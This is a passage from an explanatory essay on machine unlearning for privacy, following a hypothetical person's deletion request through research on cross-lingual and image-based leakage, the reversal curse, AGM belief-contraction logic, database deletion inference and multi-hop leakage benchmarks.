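| Russian | 95 | 85 | 5 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 |

Unlearning in the original language worked well every time. Unlearning in English removed about half of what the model had learned in German or Turkish, a little of what it had learned in Russian, and none of what it had learned in Chinese. If a German newspaper had printed the story about Camila's family, a developer who used only English questions for unlearning could easily leave the story in the model.

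The effect also depends on which language is used for unlearning. Unlearning with English questions lowered the score on the German copy by 41 points, while unlearning with German questions lowered the score on the English copy by only 17. Xiang and colleagues think it matters how closely related the languages are, whether they share an alphabet, and how much text the model has seen in each. Their results were similar for a second model and two other unlearning methods.

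The Turkish copy scored only 11 when asked in English, yet unlearning in English took 55 points off its Turkish score. Apparently, English questions reach what the model learned in Turkish even though it can't put the answer into English. In another experiment that supports this, the English-trained copy's score on German questions rose by 61 points, to about 72, when it was told to answer in English. So a German speaker may still be able to get the fact from a model that scores low in German. Anyone testing whether Camila's request has worked should also ask in one language and request the answer in another.

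*Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove both facts and stereotypes from a different model, Aya-Expanse 8B, in ten languages. Forgetting again transferred unevenly between related languages, and similar grammar predicted the transfer best. That fits English and German, but it doesn't fit Turkish very well, because Turkish lost more than any other language in the table even though its grammar is very different from that of English.

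The two studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which explanation is better. Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, complain that researchers in this area all use their own datasets and measures. They plan a common benchmark that will include Czech and Slovak, whose speakers can understand each other, and Greek, which has its own alphabet. These comparisons should help separate the influence of grammar from that of script.

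A request that covers translations should therefore name the languages, and the developer should unlearn the fact in each language in which the training data are likely to mention it. Testing the original model in every language before unlearning also helps, because a wrong answer afterward is evidence of forgetting only if the model could answer correctly before.

### The same fact from the other end

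A model may be able to name Wyatt as Camila's child but not Camila as Wyatt's mother, because it learned the fact in only one direction. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse. They trained GPT-3 on invented statements, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", and found that the model could not say who composed Abyssal Melodies. In one experiment, the training sentences always gave a description first and a name second. The model gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions, but when asked for the description that matched a name, it was right 0.1% of the time.

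The problem also occurred with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33%. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The model can infer the reverse if the prompt states the fact in one direction, but it has difficulty recalling a fact from its weights in an order it was not trained on.

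Later work suggests that this is largely due to the order in which models predict words. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse, with names kept intact, and the models became much better at reversed questions. In 2025 Shen Nie and colleagues introduced LLaDA, a language model that fills in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. It did better than GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a poem.

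A model can forget a fact in one direction and still recall it in the other. Suppose a school newsletter says that Camila drove her son Wyatt to the regatta, while a class list gives "Wyatt Ross (mother: Camila Flores)". The model may learn who Camila's son is mostly from the newsletter, and who Wyatt's mother is mostly from the list. If the developer runs gradient ascent only on questions about Camila's child, the model may still name Wyatt's mother. The forget set and the test should each include the fact in both directions.

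Here too, the unlearned model has to be compared with the original. If the newsletter was the only training document that stated the relationship, the original model may never have been able to name Wyatt's mother, so the unlearned model's failure to name her would not show that the unlearning worked. The reversal curse also doesn't give Camila much protection, because somebody who wants to know who Wyatt's mother is can ask the model about the children of each woman in the town. A model that reasons before answering could try the same search by itself, if it can think of the right candidates.

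### Pictures instead of names

Many current models accept images as well as text, so a user can show a photograph and ask where "the person in the image" was born. Liu, Chen and colleagues prepared each question in their benchmark in two versions, one that names the subject and one that shows a picture instead. They also ran every unlearning method in two versions, first with text alone and then with pictures in place of the names. These are the shares of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly before and after NPO:

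| Unlearning | Question gives the name | Question shows a picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| With text alone | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| With pictures | 62.9% | 45.2% |

Unlearning with text alone cut correct answers by 41% when the question gave the name, but by only 14% when it showed a picture. After text-only NPO, for instance, the model replied that it did not know exactly where Taylor Swift was born. When the researchers asked again with a photograph of her, it correctly answered "West Reading".

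Unlearning with pictures transferred better, with a cut of 45% for picture questions and 26% for questions that used names. The same imbalance appeared with all four methods, whether the researchers adjusted all the weights or only a small added set, and in a larger model with 32 billion weights. They used different pictures for unlearning and testing, so the model hadn't simply learned to refuse one photograph.

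The results do not explain why training on pictures transfers better. One possibility is that a model has to identify the person in a picture before it can recall anything about them, so training on pictures also affects what the model does with the name. Text-only training may mostly affect the step from the written name to the fact. No run combined the two kinds of unlearning, so it is also unclear whether using both would give the better result in each column.

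Their benchmark avoids the problem that makes the translated questions from Microsoft and Amherst hard to interpret, because they kept only subjects that the models recognised both by name and from a picture. This also limits how far the results apply to private people. Most models have probably never been trained on a captioned photograph of Camila. But if her blog was full of them, a request that mentions only her name could leave her exposed to anyone who has her picture.

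### How wording in training affects removal

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the wording of the original documents also affects unlearning. Reading a fact in several wordings could plausibly make it harder to remove, because the model may remember it more firmly. But earlier research suggests that varied wording also helps models store facts in a more orderly way, which might make a single fact easier to remove.

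Eval-DU+ and TOFU+ extend two datasets about fictional people. Eval-DU+ has 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 people, and TOFU+ is based on the 200 fictional authors in TOFU. Each fact is written in several ways, and small models were trained on either one wording or three. For example, "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" becomes "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". The wording changes, but the direction, from son to father, stays the same.

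They then removed some of the facts with two methods. One was gradient ascent, and the other trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. To test whether a model retained a fact, they measured how likely it was to correctly complete a description it had not seen during training or unlearning. They ran each method at several strengths and compared how much other knowledge the model lost for a given amount of forgetting.

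Both arguments were partly right. Removal was harder when only the facts to be removed had several wordings in training, and easier when only the other facts did. Removal worked better overall when every fact had three wordings than when every fact had one.

This may help Camila. If two or three pages mention her child in similar words, while thousands of pages describe better-known people in many different ways, her case resembles the easiest one in the experiment. A celebrity's marriage, reported in hundreds of ways, would be harder to remove. This is an extrapolation, because Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri added facts to finished models rather than training one from scratch on web text.

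The arrangement of facts in a document also affected how hard they were to remove. In another set of experiments, the models trained on whole paragraphs, such as a short biography that gives a man's year of birth, job, wife and children. Removing one fact while keeping the others was much harder than when each fact had its own text. It was easier when every fact in the paragraph had its own sentence, and removing everything in a paragraph at once was also easier.

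Most real documents mix facts in this way, including the sentence about Camila, Wyatt and the regatta. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that developers who expect deletion requests should prepare for them before training. For instance, a company that trains a chatbot on staff records could keep home addresses apart from job descriptions and write each record in several wordings. Developers can't do either for web material that a model has already been trained on.

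## Working out which other facts must go: the logic of removal

Suppose the developer has removed "Camila's child is Wyatt" from the model in every wording, in every language and from both ends. The model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. Under the rules that Wu, Yadav and colleagues adopted for their invented families, those two facts imply the one that has gone, so at least one of them has to go too. (They call removal that also blocks such inferences "deep unlearning".)

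Logicians have worked on this problem since the 1980s, though for an ideal reasoner rather than a chatbot. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory, called AGM after their initials, in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied how legal codes change, where a similar difficulty arises because repealing a rule achieves nothing if two other rules together still imply it. In AGM, contraction means giving up a statement so that what remains no longer implies it.

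### Five requirements

Let K be everything the reasoner believes, and K ÷ t what is left after giving up t. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates, or requirements, for contraction. One of them, closure, requires K ÷ t to contain everything that follows from it. These are the other five:

| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | K ÷ t does not imply t, unless t is a truth of logic |
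| Inclusion | K ÷ t contains nothing that was not in K |
| Vacuity | if K did not imply t in the first place, K ÷ t is the same as K |
| Extensionality | if t and s are logically equivalent, K ÷ t is the same as K ÷ s |
| Recovery | adding t back to K ÷ t restores everything that was in K |

A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for Camila's child fails the success postulate if it still knows who her husband is and whose father he is, because the child's identity follows from those facts. The inclusion postulate forbids adding beliefs, so it rules out overwriting the child's name with a false one. The vacuity postulate requires leaving the model unchanged if it never knew the fact. A developer who runs gradient ascent on such a fact may damage other knowledge.

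Extensionality sets a standard of sameness by requiring that removing either of two logically equivalent statements have exactly the same result. "Camila's child is Wyatt" and "it is false that Camila's child is not Wyatt" therefore count as the same target. The standard is coarse. If arithmetic counts as part of the logic, the code to the safe is one target however it is written, whether as 16,777,216 or as the product of 24 twos. "Wyatt's mother is Camila" and "Camila's child is Wyatt" are different targets, because the first implies the second but the second does not imply the first. If a model has to forget only the first, it may keep the second.

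### Belief sets and belief bases

In AGM, K is a belief set, which contains every logical consequence of its members. So anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* also believes that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended this idealisation by treating a belief set as what people are committed to believing, whether or not they have thought of it. What a language model can recall falls well short of such a set, since it often fails to recall a fact when the question is reversed.

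A belief base lists only the beliefs that someone holds independently. The person's other beliefs follow from these and disappear when they lose that support. A base resembles a dataset of facts more than a belief set does, and it preserves a distinction that a belief set loses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob holds the first independently, and also believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to.

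Two models could give the same answers about Camila's family but need different facts removed, because one memorised each answer and the other infers some from the rest.

Belief bases also call for a stronger version of extensionality, called uniformity. Rocha and Wassermann explain in *Postulates Here, Postulates Everywhere* that if two statements are implied by exactly the same subsets of the base, removing either must have the same result. Whether two requests have the same target therefore depends on what else the model knows. If Wyatt is the only child the base connects with Camila, then every group of facts that implies "Camila's child is Wyatt" also implies "Camila has a child", and vice versa. Under uniformity, a request to forget either statement has the same result, even though the two are not logically equivalent. If the base also includes a second child, some facts imply that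 Camila has a child without implying that Wyatt is her child, so uniformity no longer requires the same result.

### Finding what to delete

Suppose the model's base contains five facts:

- t: Camila's child is Wyatt.
- a: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- b: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- c: Xavier's child is Wyatt.
- d: Wyatt's mother is Camila.

Kernel contraction, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson introduced in 1994, starts by finding every kernel of the target. A kernel is a set of facts that implies the target and would no longer do so if it lost any member. There are four:

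- {t}, because a statement implies itself
- {d}, because a mother's son is her child
- {a, b}, because the children of a woman's husband count as hers, and Wyatt's father is that husband
- {a, c}, for the same reason, starting from Xavier's side

{a, b, c} also implies t, but it isn't a kernel, because it can spare b or c.

The next step is to take at least one fact out of every kernel. The first two leave no choice, so t and d must go. Removing a breaks both of the remaining kernels at once. If a stays, b has to go because of {a, b}, and c has to go because of {a, c}. That leaves two minimal deletion sets, meaning sets whose removal makes the target underivable and which contain no unnecessary fact:

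- {t, d, a}, which leaves the two facts about Xavier and Wyatt
- {t, d, b, c}, which leaves only the marriage

The procedure does not guarantee a minimal result. Someone who works through the kernels one at a time might remove b from {a, b} and then a from {a, c}. This removes the target t, but b could have been kept once a was gone. Hansson's relevance postulate rules this out. Roughly, it allows a fact to be removed only if keeping it could have brought the target back, given everything that survives. Here b fails the test, because b implies t only together with a, and a already implies t together with the surviving c. According to Rocha and Wassermann, a weaker requirement called core-retainment suits kernel contraction. It allows b to be removed as long as b helps to imply the target in some subset of the original base.

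Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson had instead asked which facts could stay. The largest subsets of the five facts that do not imply t are {b, c} and {a}. In their method, partial meet contraction, the reasoner selects the best of these subsets and keeps only the facts that all the selected subsets share. A developer who can't decide and selects both keeps nothing, since {b, c} and {a} have no facts in common.

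### The husband or the father?

Both minimal deletion sets remove the target, so logic alone does not determine which one to use. Nayak, Chen and Lin point out in *Forgetting and Update* that giving up a belief requires a choice from outside logic, such as a ranking of beliefs. Almeida and Casals (2026) add in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory offers little guidance on where such a ranking should come from.

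Judged by size, {t, d, a} is the better set, because it deletes three facts instead of four. But b and c both record the tie between Xavier and Wyatt, and the two sets would be the same size if the dataset recorded it only once. Counting deleted facts also ignores what follows from them. Suppose Xavier has a second son, Reid, and the model can connect Reid with Camila only through the marriage. Deleting the marriage would remove that connection too, while deleting b and c would preserve it. Rocha and Wassermann report that nobody disputes the principle of minimal change, but that there is no agreed way to measure it.

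Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, or how useful they are for explaining and finding things out. The least entrenched go first, so a reasoner would normally give up a single fact before a law of nature. The marriage is probably more entrenched than Xavier's tie to Wyatt, because it also connects Camila with Reid and a set of in-laws. Ranking by entrenchment therefore favours {t, d, b, c}, the opposite of ranking by size. The rule about husbands' children is more entrenched still. Giving it up would block both two-fact routes to the target, but Camila's neighbour already knows the rule.

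Neither criterion accounts for why Camila made the request. If she is worried about a neighbour who knows her husband, deleting the marriage won't help, because the neighbour needs only the name of Wyatt's father from the model. If she is worried about a parent at the school who knows Wyatt's father, the marriage should be deleted. Xavier and Wyatt also have interests, though neither has asked for anything. The marriage is data about Camila, but b and c don't mention her, so she may find it harder to demand their erasure. For a privacy request, these considerations should count for more than size or entrenchment, but the developer can't infer them from the facts and has to ask.

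Sometimes the developer can avoid the choice by weakening a fact instead of deleting it. For example, "Camila's husband is Xavier" can be replaced with "Camila is married", which follows from it but doesn't help anyone deduce who her child is. The inclusion postulate forbids adding the weaker statement to a belief base that did not already list it. Rocha and Wassermann therefore discuss a looser postulate, logical inclusion, which allows the new base to contain anything that followed from the old one. The result resembles logical subtraction, which kept the drive to the regatta and dropped the family tie.

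In what logicians call shielded contraction, the reasoner refuses to give up certain beliefs. A developer's retain set has much the same effect. If it contains the marriage, {t, d, b, c} is the only option left. If it also contains the name of Wyatt's father, no removal can succeed, and the developer would do well to notice this before training.

### How hard the calculation is

A person can find the kernels of five facts by hand, but the number of minimal deletion sets can grow quickly as facts are added. If a target followed from ten separate pairs of facts, with no fact in more than one pair, removing it would mean deleting one fact from each pair, which could be done in 2^10, or 1,024, ways. With twenty pairs there would be more than a million.

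A hitting set contains at least one member of every kernel, and *An Algorithmic Study of Kernel Contraction in EL* applies this idea to a simple logic for describing concepts. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large case. AGM's own operations are co-NP-complete in the worst case, according to Almeida and Casals, so exact methods are impractical for large collections of beliefs. Part of the difficulty is that checking whether complicated statements imply a target can mean trying every combination of true and false, and 50 basic statements have over a thousand trillion combinations. Family facts are easier because each rule adds a new fact when certain others are present.

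Some contractions are not computable. Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, call a logic finitary if it can express only finitely many statements that differ in meaning. Contraction is always computable in such a logic. Every other logic they consider has infinitely many contractions that satisfy the AGM postulates but that no program can compute. One such logic describes events over endless time, and can distinguish "Mauricio swims every day" from "Mauricio swims infinitely often". For that logic, they also construct an infinite class of contractions that a program can compute. A fixed list of facts about one family is finitary, so Camila's developer only has to worry about speed.

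### The same problem in databases

Some database rows are computed from stored rows, so an administrator can remove them only by deleting stored rows. Suppose one table lists marriages, another lists children's fathers, and the database combines them into a list of women and their husbands' children. To remove "Camila, Wyatt" from the combined list, the administrator has to delete either Camila's marriage or the entry for Wyatt's father. Deleting the marriage also removes "Camila, Reid", because Reid has the same father. In 2002, Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan studied how to choose deletions that remove as few other rows as possible. They found that the problem is easy for some kinds of query and NP-hard for others.

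The reverse problem is that a deleted value can sometimes be inferred from the data that remains. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a company to delete her salary band. The table still shows her team, job title, level and manager. The other three employees at her level are all in band B4, so a reader can guess that she is too. If the company also deletes her level, a reader can still narrow it down from her manager, and her team and title give a separate clue to her pay. Deleting everything about her would stop these inferences but seriously damage the company's records.

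The extra deletions can also reveal information. Suppose team and title predict pay only in band B3 and above. If the company blanks out those two entries, anyone who knows how it chooses what to delete can infer that her pay is probably in that range. Chakraborty and colleagues find that most existing systems control only what remains visible and ignore the pattern of deletions. A language model could leak in the same way. For example, a neighbour may wonder why it can name the husband of every married woman in the town except Camila.

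### Should a lost belief come back?

Recovery is the most disputed of the AGM postulates, though some cases seem to support it. If a woman stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds the dollar, she seems to end up believing just what she did before.

Hansson's best-known counterexample to recovery concerns Cleopatra. A man reads in a book that she had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend tells him that the book is a historical novel, so he gives up the belief that she had a child, and with it the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter. Later he learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. He should now believe that, but recovery also requires him to believe again in both the son and the daughter, though he has no reason to believe in either.

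Recovery requires a reasoner who gives up p to keep "if p, then q" for every other belief q. The man must still believe that if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter. In an unlearned model, these conditionals would be a serious leak. Suppose Camila asks the model to forget that she has a child at all. If it satisfied recovery, it would regain Wyatt's name as soon as a user mentioned that she was a mother.

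It is difficult to drop recovery and keep the rest of the theory. One replacement requires every lost belief to have contributed in some way to implying the target. For belief sets, this requirement implies recovery, although it sounds weaker. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco's severe withdrawal avoids recovery but has an absurd consequence. Take any two beliefs that are not truths of logic, such as a scholar's beliefs that her car is outside her house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, either giving up the first means she must lose the second, or giving up the second means she must lose the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes finding a plausible contraction for belief sets without recovery as an open problem.

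Belief bases mostly avoid this problem. If a base contains "the coin was tossed" and "the coin landed heads", a reasoner who gives up the first must also give up the second, because a coin that landed heads was tossed. Adding the first back does not restore the second. The same goes for Camila's family after the developer deletes {t, d, a}. If a user then tells the model that Camila has a child, the two remaining facts about Xavier and Wyatt don't identify the child, although they do if the user tells it that her husband is Xavier.

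### Forgetting a word instead of a fact

Logicians also study a different operation, which they call forgetting. Nayak and colleagues use a nursery rhyme to contrast it with contraction. Contraction determines what to believe if one can no longer support the claim that the cook killed Cock Robin, while forgetting determines what to believe if one's language had no concept of killing. Eiter and Kern-Isberner, in *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective*, draw a similar distinction between removing white wine from a body of knowledge about food and removing the claim that white wine goes well with fish.

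Delgrande (2017), in *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting*, traces the method for simple statements back to George Boole in 1854. Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter extended it in 1994 to facts and relations in a richer logic. To forget p, replace it everywhere by "true", then replace it everywhere by "false", and join the two results with "or". Take the statements "r implies p" and "p implies q":

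1. With p replaced by "true", the first statement holds automatically and the second reduces to q. The result is q.
2. With p replaced by "false", the first statement reduces to "not r" and the second holds automatically. The result is "not r".
3. Joined with "or", these give "q or not r", which is another way of saying "r implies q".

So p has gone, but the connection it provided between r and q remains. Suppose p is "Camila is a parent", r is "Camila is on the school's parent list" and q is "Camila gets the newsletter". The reasoner still knows that if Camila is on the list, she gets the newsletter.

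Unlike contraction, this operation requires no choices, but it offers Camila little protection. Suppose the developer adds the family rules to the base as statements and then forgets t. With t replaced by "true", the rules that lead to t hold automatically, leaving a, b, c and d. With t replaced by "false", the base contradicts itself, so joining the two versions with "or" gives the first version. The reasoner can no longer express "Camila's child is Wyatt", but the base still implies that his mother is Camila.

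Forgetting a name suits a request about a person better. Under Delgrande's definition, the reasoner keeps every consequence that it can state without the forgotten term. If the term is Camila's name, the reasoner loses "Camila's husband is Xavier" but keeps "Xavier has a wife". It also keeps "Xavier's wife is Wyatt's mother", which is all the neighbour needs.

It can also matter whether a model is asked to forget *that* something is so or *whether* it is so. *Forgetting complex propositions* (2015) treats forgetting whether as giving up both a statement and its negation. Suppose a model has to forget that certain people have diabetes. Contraction has nothing to remove for people the model believes to be healthy, so it still answers "no" for them. When it answers "I don't know" for someone else, a user can guess that the person has diabetes. Forgetting whether each person has diabetes removes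 this clue.

### Evidence that falls short of proof

All these methods deal with what the remaining facts imply, but facts that don't imply a conclusion may still convince a reader of it. Suppose the developer has deleted t, d and a, and 100 women in the town are equally likely to be Wyatt's mother. A neighbour with no other information gives Camila a 1% chance. The model retains three clues: she and Wyatt share an address, she drove him to the regatta, and she came to his school prize-giving. Assume that each clue is ten times as likely if she is his mother as if she isn't, and that the clues are otherwise independent. One clue then raises the chance to about 9%, two to 50% and all three to 91%.

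No combination of the clues implies that Wyatt is her child, so none of them belongs to a kernel. Kernel contraction therefore keeps them all, and deleting them would violate the relevance postulate.

A developer might count a fact as known if the model gives it a probability above some limit. Henry Kyburg proposed such a rule for belief in 1961. With a limit of 95%, the model might give a probability of 96% to the marriage, 96% to Xavier being Wyatt's father, and 94% to both being true. It would then count as knowing each fact but not the two together. The target follows from the pair, so its probability is at least 94%. If it is exactly 94%, it is below the limit, and the developer can report that the model has forgotten who Camila's child is.

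Chakraborty and colleagues suggest limiting how far the remaining data and the pattern of deletions may shift a reader's belief from a stated starting point. One natural starting point is what the reader could have inferred if the database had never stored the value, which is similar to the retraining standard. In Camila's case, deleting one clue brings the neighbour's belief back to 50%, and deleting two brings it back to 9%. Each deletion also removes something true and harmless from the model, such as who drove to the regatta. Treating every weak clue as proof would lead to far too many deletions, while ignoring weak clues overlooks how they add up. Even a good compromise may not last, because a new document can strengthen an old clue after the developer has finished.

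## Removing too little and too much: experiments with implied facts

Logic can identify the sets of facts whose deletion would stop anyone from deducing who Camila's child is. Experiments can test whether an unlearning method deletes one of those sets from a model and leaves the other facts intact. They usually start from the work of Wu and colleagues, who invented Camila's family.

### Four methods and 700 invented facts

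Wu and colleagues made up 100 people across four generations, with 400 facts about family ties and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They also wrote 48 rules that connect the family ties with one another. Real facts would have been more convincing, but the available databases had gaps. One listed a country as another's neighbour but not the reverse. It is also hard to find the right prompt to check whether a model knows a real fact.

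They trained four models on these facts, the largest with 8 billion weights, and removed 55 family ties, one at a time. They used four removal methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. The third, task vectors, subtracts the weight change that comes from overtraining a copy of the model on the target. The fourth, a version of Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method, makes the model less likely to use words that an overtrained copy favours.

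After each removal, the researchers also asked the model about the other facts. For the relationship between Camila and Wyatt, the question would be "Who is Wyatt Ross to Camila Flores?" and the right answer "Child". Because the question supplies both names, it tests whether someone who already suspects the relationship could confirm it, not whether a stranger could learn Wyatt's name.

They scored each removal against a minimal deletion set, choosing the one that the method came closest to deleting in full:

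recall = facts in the set that the method removed ÷ all facts in the set

accuracy = facts outside the set that the model still knows ÷ all facts outside the set

In the five-fact example, the minimal deletion sets were {t, d, a} and {t, d, b, c}. Suppose a method removes t, b and d. That is two of the three facts in the first set and three of the four in the second, so its recall is 3/4. Its accuracy is perfect because the method did not remove the only fact outside the second set, the marriage (a). But the target still follows from a and c, since Camila's husband is Xavier and Xavier's child is Wyatt.

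Any recall below 1 means that the target still follows from the remaining facts. A group of deletions that blocks every derivation must contain at least one minimal deletion set in full, so its recall against that set is 1. Wu and colleagues used a more lenient threshold of 0.8. Finding the best set is generally too slow, so they compared each result with a random sample of sets, which made the test slightly harsher. The table shows the average share of other facts that the models kept once a method reached the threshold.

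| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Harry Potter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Even the best combination lost 23% of the other facts to remove one. With that loss limited to 20%, the best average recall was 0.75. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone without much damage, so the difficulty lies in removing the supporting facts too.

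The losses were also uneven. With gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family ties. If Camila's request damaged a model in this way, the model would lose more facts about her relatives than about strangers. The larger models did better, perhaps because they better represent how facts are related, though the four models differ in more than size.

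### Questions that take several steps

That experiment used rules to make the deductions. A user is more likely to ask the model an indirect question and let it work out the answer. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generated such questions automatically. Before unlearning, they asked a model about Stephen King, broke its answers into simple facts, asked about the people and things in those facts, and repeated the process. This produced a knowledge graph, a network in which each link is a fact. They then turned paths through the network into questions, with longer paths giving questions that take more steps to answer.

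They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B to make it forget the people in the RWKU benchmark, and used only questions that the original model could answer. The last column is an average over the 12 methods.

| Steps | Example | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Who wrote *The Shining*? | 98.6% | 20.1% |
| Two | Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance? | 97.2% | 27.0% |
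| Three | Who wrote the book whose protagonist is the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel? | 84.1% | 33.9% |

The unlearned models did better on longer questions, even though the original model found them harder. They retained about 20% of the original model's success on one-step questions and 40% on three-step questions, and all 12 methods leaked more with each added step. Replacing names in the middle of a two-step question with aliases raised the average from 27.0% to 29.4%. Telling the model to solve the question step by step made almost no difference.

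To explain this, Shah and colleagues used a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into words. In a direct question about *The Shining*, the name "Stephen King" appeared mostly in the middle layers. In the question about Jack Torrance, the book's title appeared in roughly the first third of the layers and its author's name later. If unlearning mainly disrupts the middle layers, the later route could survive. This fits the finding by Hochman and colleagues that models usually have a second route to a fact, but the evidence only shows where the names appear in the original model. A question about Jack Torrance also resembles text about Stephen King less than a direct question does, which may partly explain why the model can still answer it.

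The method depends on a model that readily generates text about the target. Shah and colleagues warn that this is difficult for obscure or expert knowledge. A model that can state only five facts about Camila would give a tester very little to build on, so someone would have to supply her family tree.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) also used real facts. It had language models judge whether a target fact could still be inferred from related facts, given how confident the unlearned model was in each related fact. It likewise concluded that ordinary tests often overstate forgetting.

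### Six kinds of inference

A chain of facts is only one way to reach a conclusion. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark, compares six kinds of inference on three models and six unlearning methods. Its facts come from the Harry Potter books and Wikidata, a public database. GPT-4o wrote the questions, which don't mention the fact to be forgotten.

Their score is the share of the original accuracy lost through unlearning. If a model answered 90% of the questions correctly before unlearning and 45% afterwards, the score is 50%. A negative score means the model's accuracy improved. The table shows the six kinds applied to Camila, with scores for two methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The second method, attention shifting, reduces the model's attention to important words in the forget set.

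| Kind of inference | Example | Task vector | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct question) | Who is Camila's child? | 59.0% | 5.8% |
| Chain | Which school does Camila's child attend? | 63.5% | −16.3% |
| Applying a rule | Children of staff swim free at the pool where Camila works. Who swims free because of her? | 52.7% | −54.8% |
| Two names for one person | Who is Marigold Finch's child? | 39.8% | 61.5% |
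| Two conditions | Who is the child of both Camila and Xavier? | 69.4% | 72.5% |
| Elimination | Who in Camila's house is neither her husband nor the lodger? | 34.9% | 71.0% |
| Reasoning backwards | Everyone in the Tuesday club is childless. Is Camila in it? | 27.6% | −43.9% |

The two methods fail on different kinds of reasoning. The task vector removed about 60% of the model's ability to answer direct questions and chains, but less than half that much on backward reasoning, so a developer who tested only the first two would overestimate how much it had removed. Attention shifting did well on elimination but made the model better at applying rules.

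Some of the surviving answers may be guesses. In one of the benchmark's examples, the forgotten fact is that Louis Joseph was a French citizen, and the model is asked on which continent he held citizenship. A model that has lost the fact could still answer "Europe" because of his name. Answers to yes-or-no questions are even easier to guess. The scores are therefore better for comparing kinds of inference than for measuring how much knowledge is left.

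No method combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery attempts, and intact reasoning. On the Wikidata facts, PALU reached a forgetting score of 93.0% with Llama but halved the model's score on a reasoning test. RMU kept 99.2% of the reasoning score but left much of the target knowledge in place.

### Facts that no document states

In all these experiments, somebody had written the supporting facts down. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a model can learn a fact that appears in none of its training texts. They trained GPT-3.5 on distances between Paris and other cities, such as 16,900 kilometres to Sydney, but the new training data called Paris only "City 50337" and never identified it. The other cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers slightly altered the distances so that the model could not match them with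 memorised figures.

The researchers trained each model on about 5,000 such statements for each of five hidden cities. When asked for a numbered city's real name, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also often pick out the local food. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements into the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. The model therefore seems to have inferred the cities' identities during training and stored them in its weights.

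In another task, the models saw single coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models' stated probabilities were often wrong, but for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, the researchers could tell from them which of the two coins the model had trained on.

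A developer could therefore delete every page that names Wyatt as Camila's child, retrain the model, and find that it had inferred the relationship from the clues about the shared address, the regatta and the school prize-giving.

Camila's case is harder for the model, though. It would have only three clues among trillions of words, while GPT-3.5 had 5,000 statements about a single city and little else to learn. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable and thought it unlikely to matter for safety in the models of 2024. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and today's models are far stronger than either, so I would not rely on that judgement now.

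*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related inference, in which a model uses facts from earlier training data to explain later examples. Suppose an old page says that Wyatt's mother signs her letters with a drawing of a finch, and later training data describe a letter from Camila signed with such a drawing. Neither text says that Camila is Wyatt's mother, so a developer who checks documents one at a time would approve both.

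### Which consequences should change?

A request to forget one fact raises the question of how the model's knowledge of related facts should change. Model editing, which replaces facts in a model with new ones, raises the same question. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems, several of which apply to unlearning.

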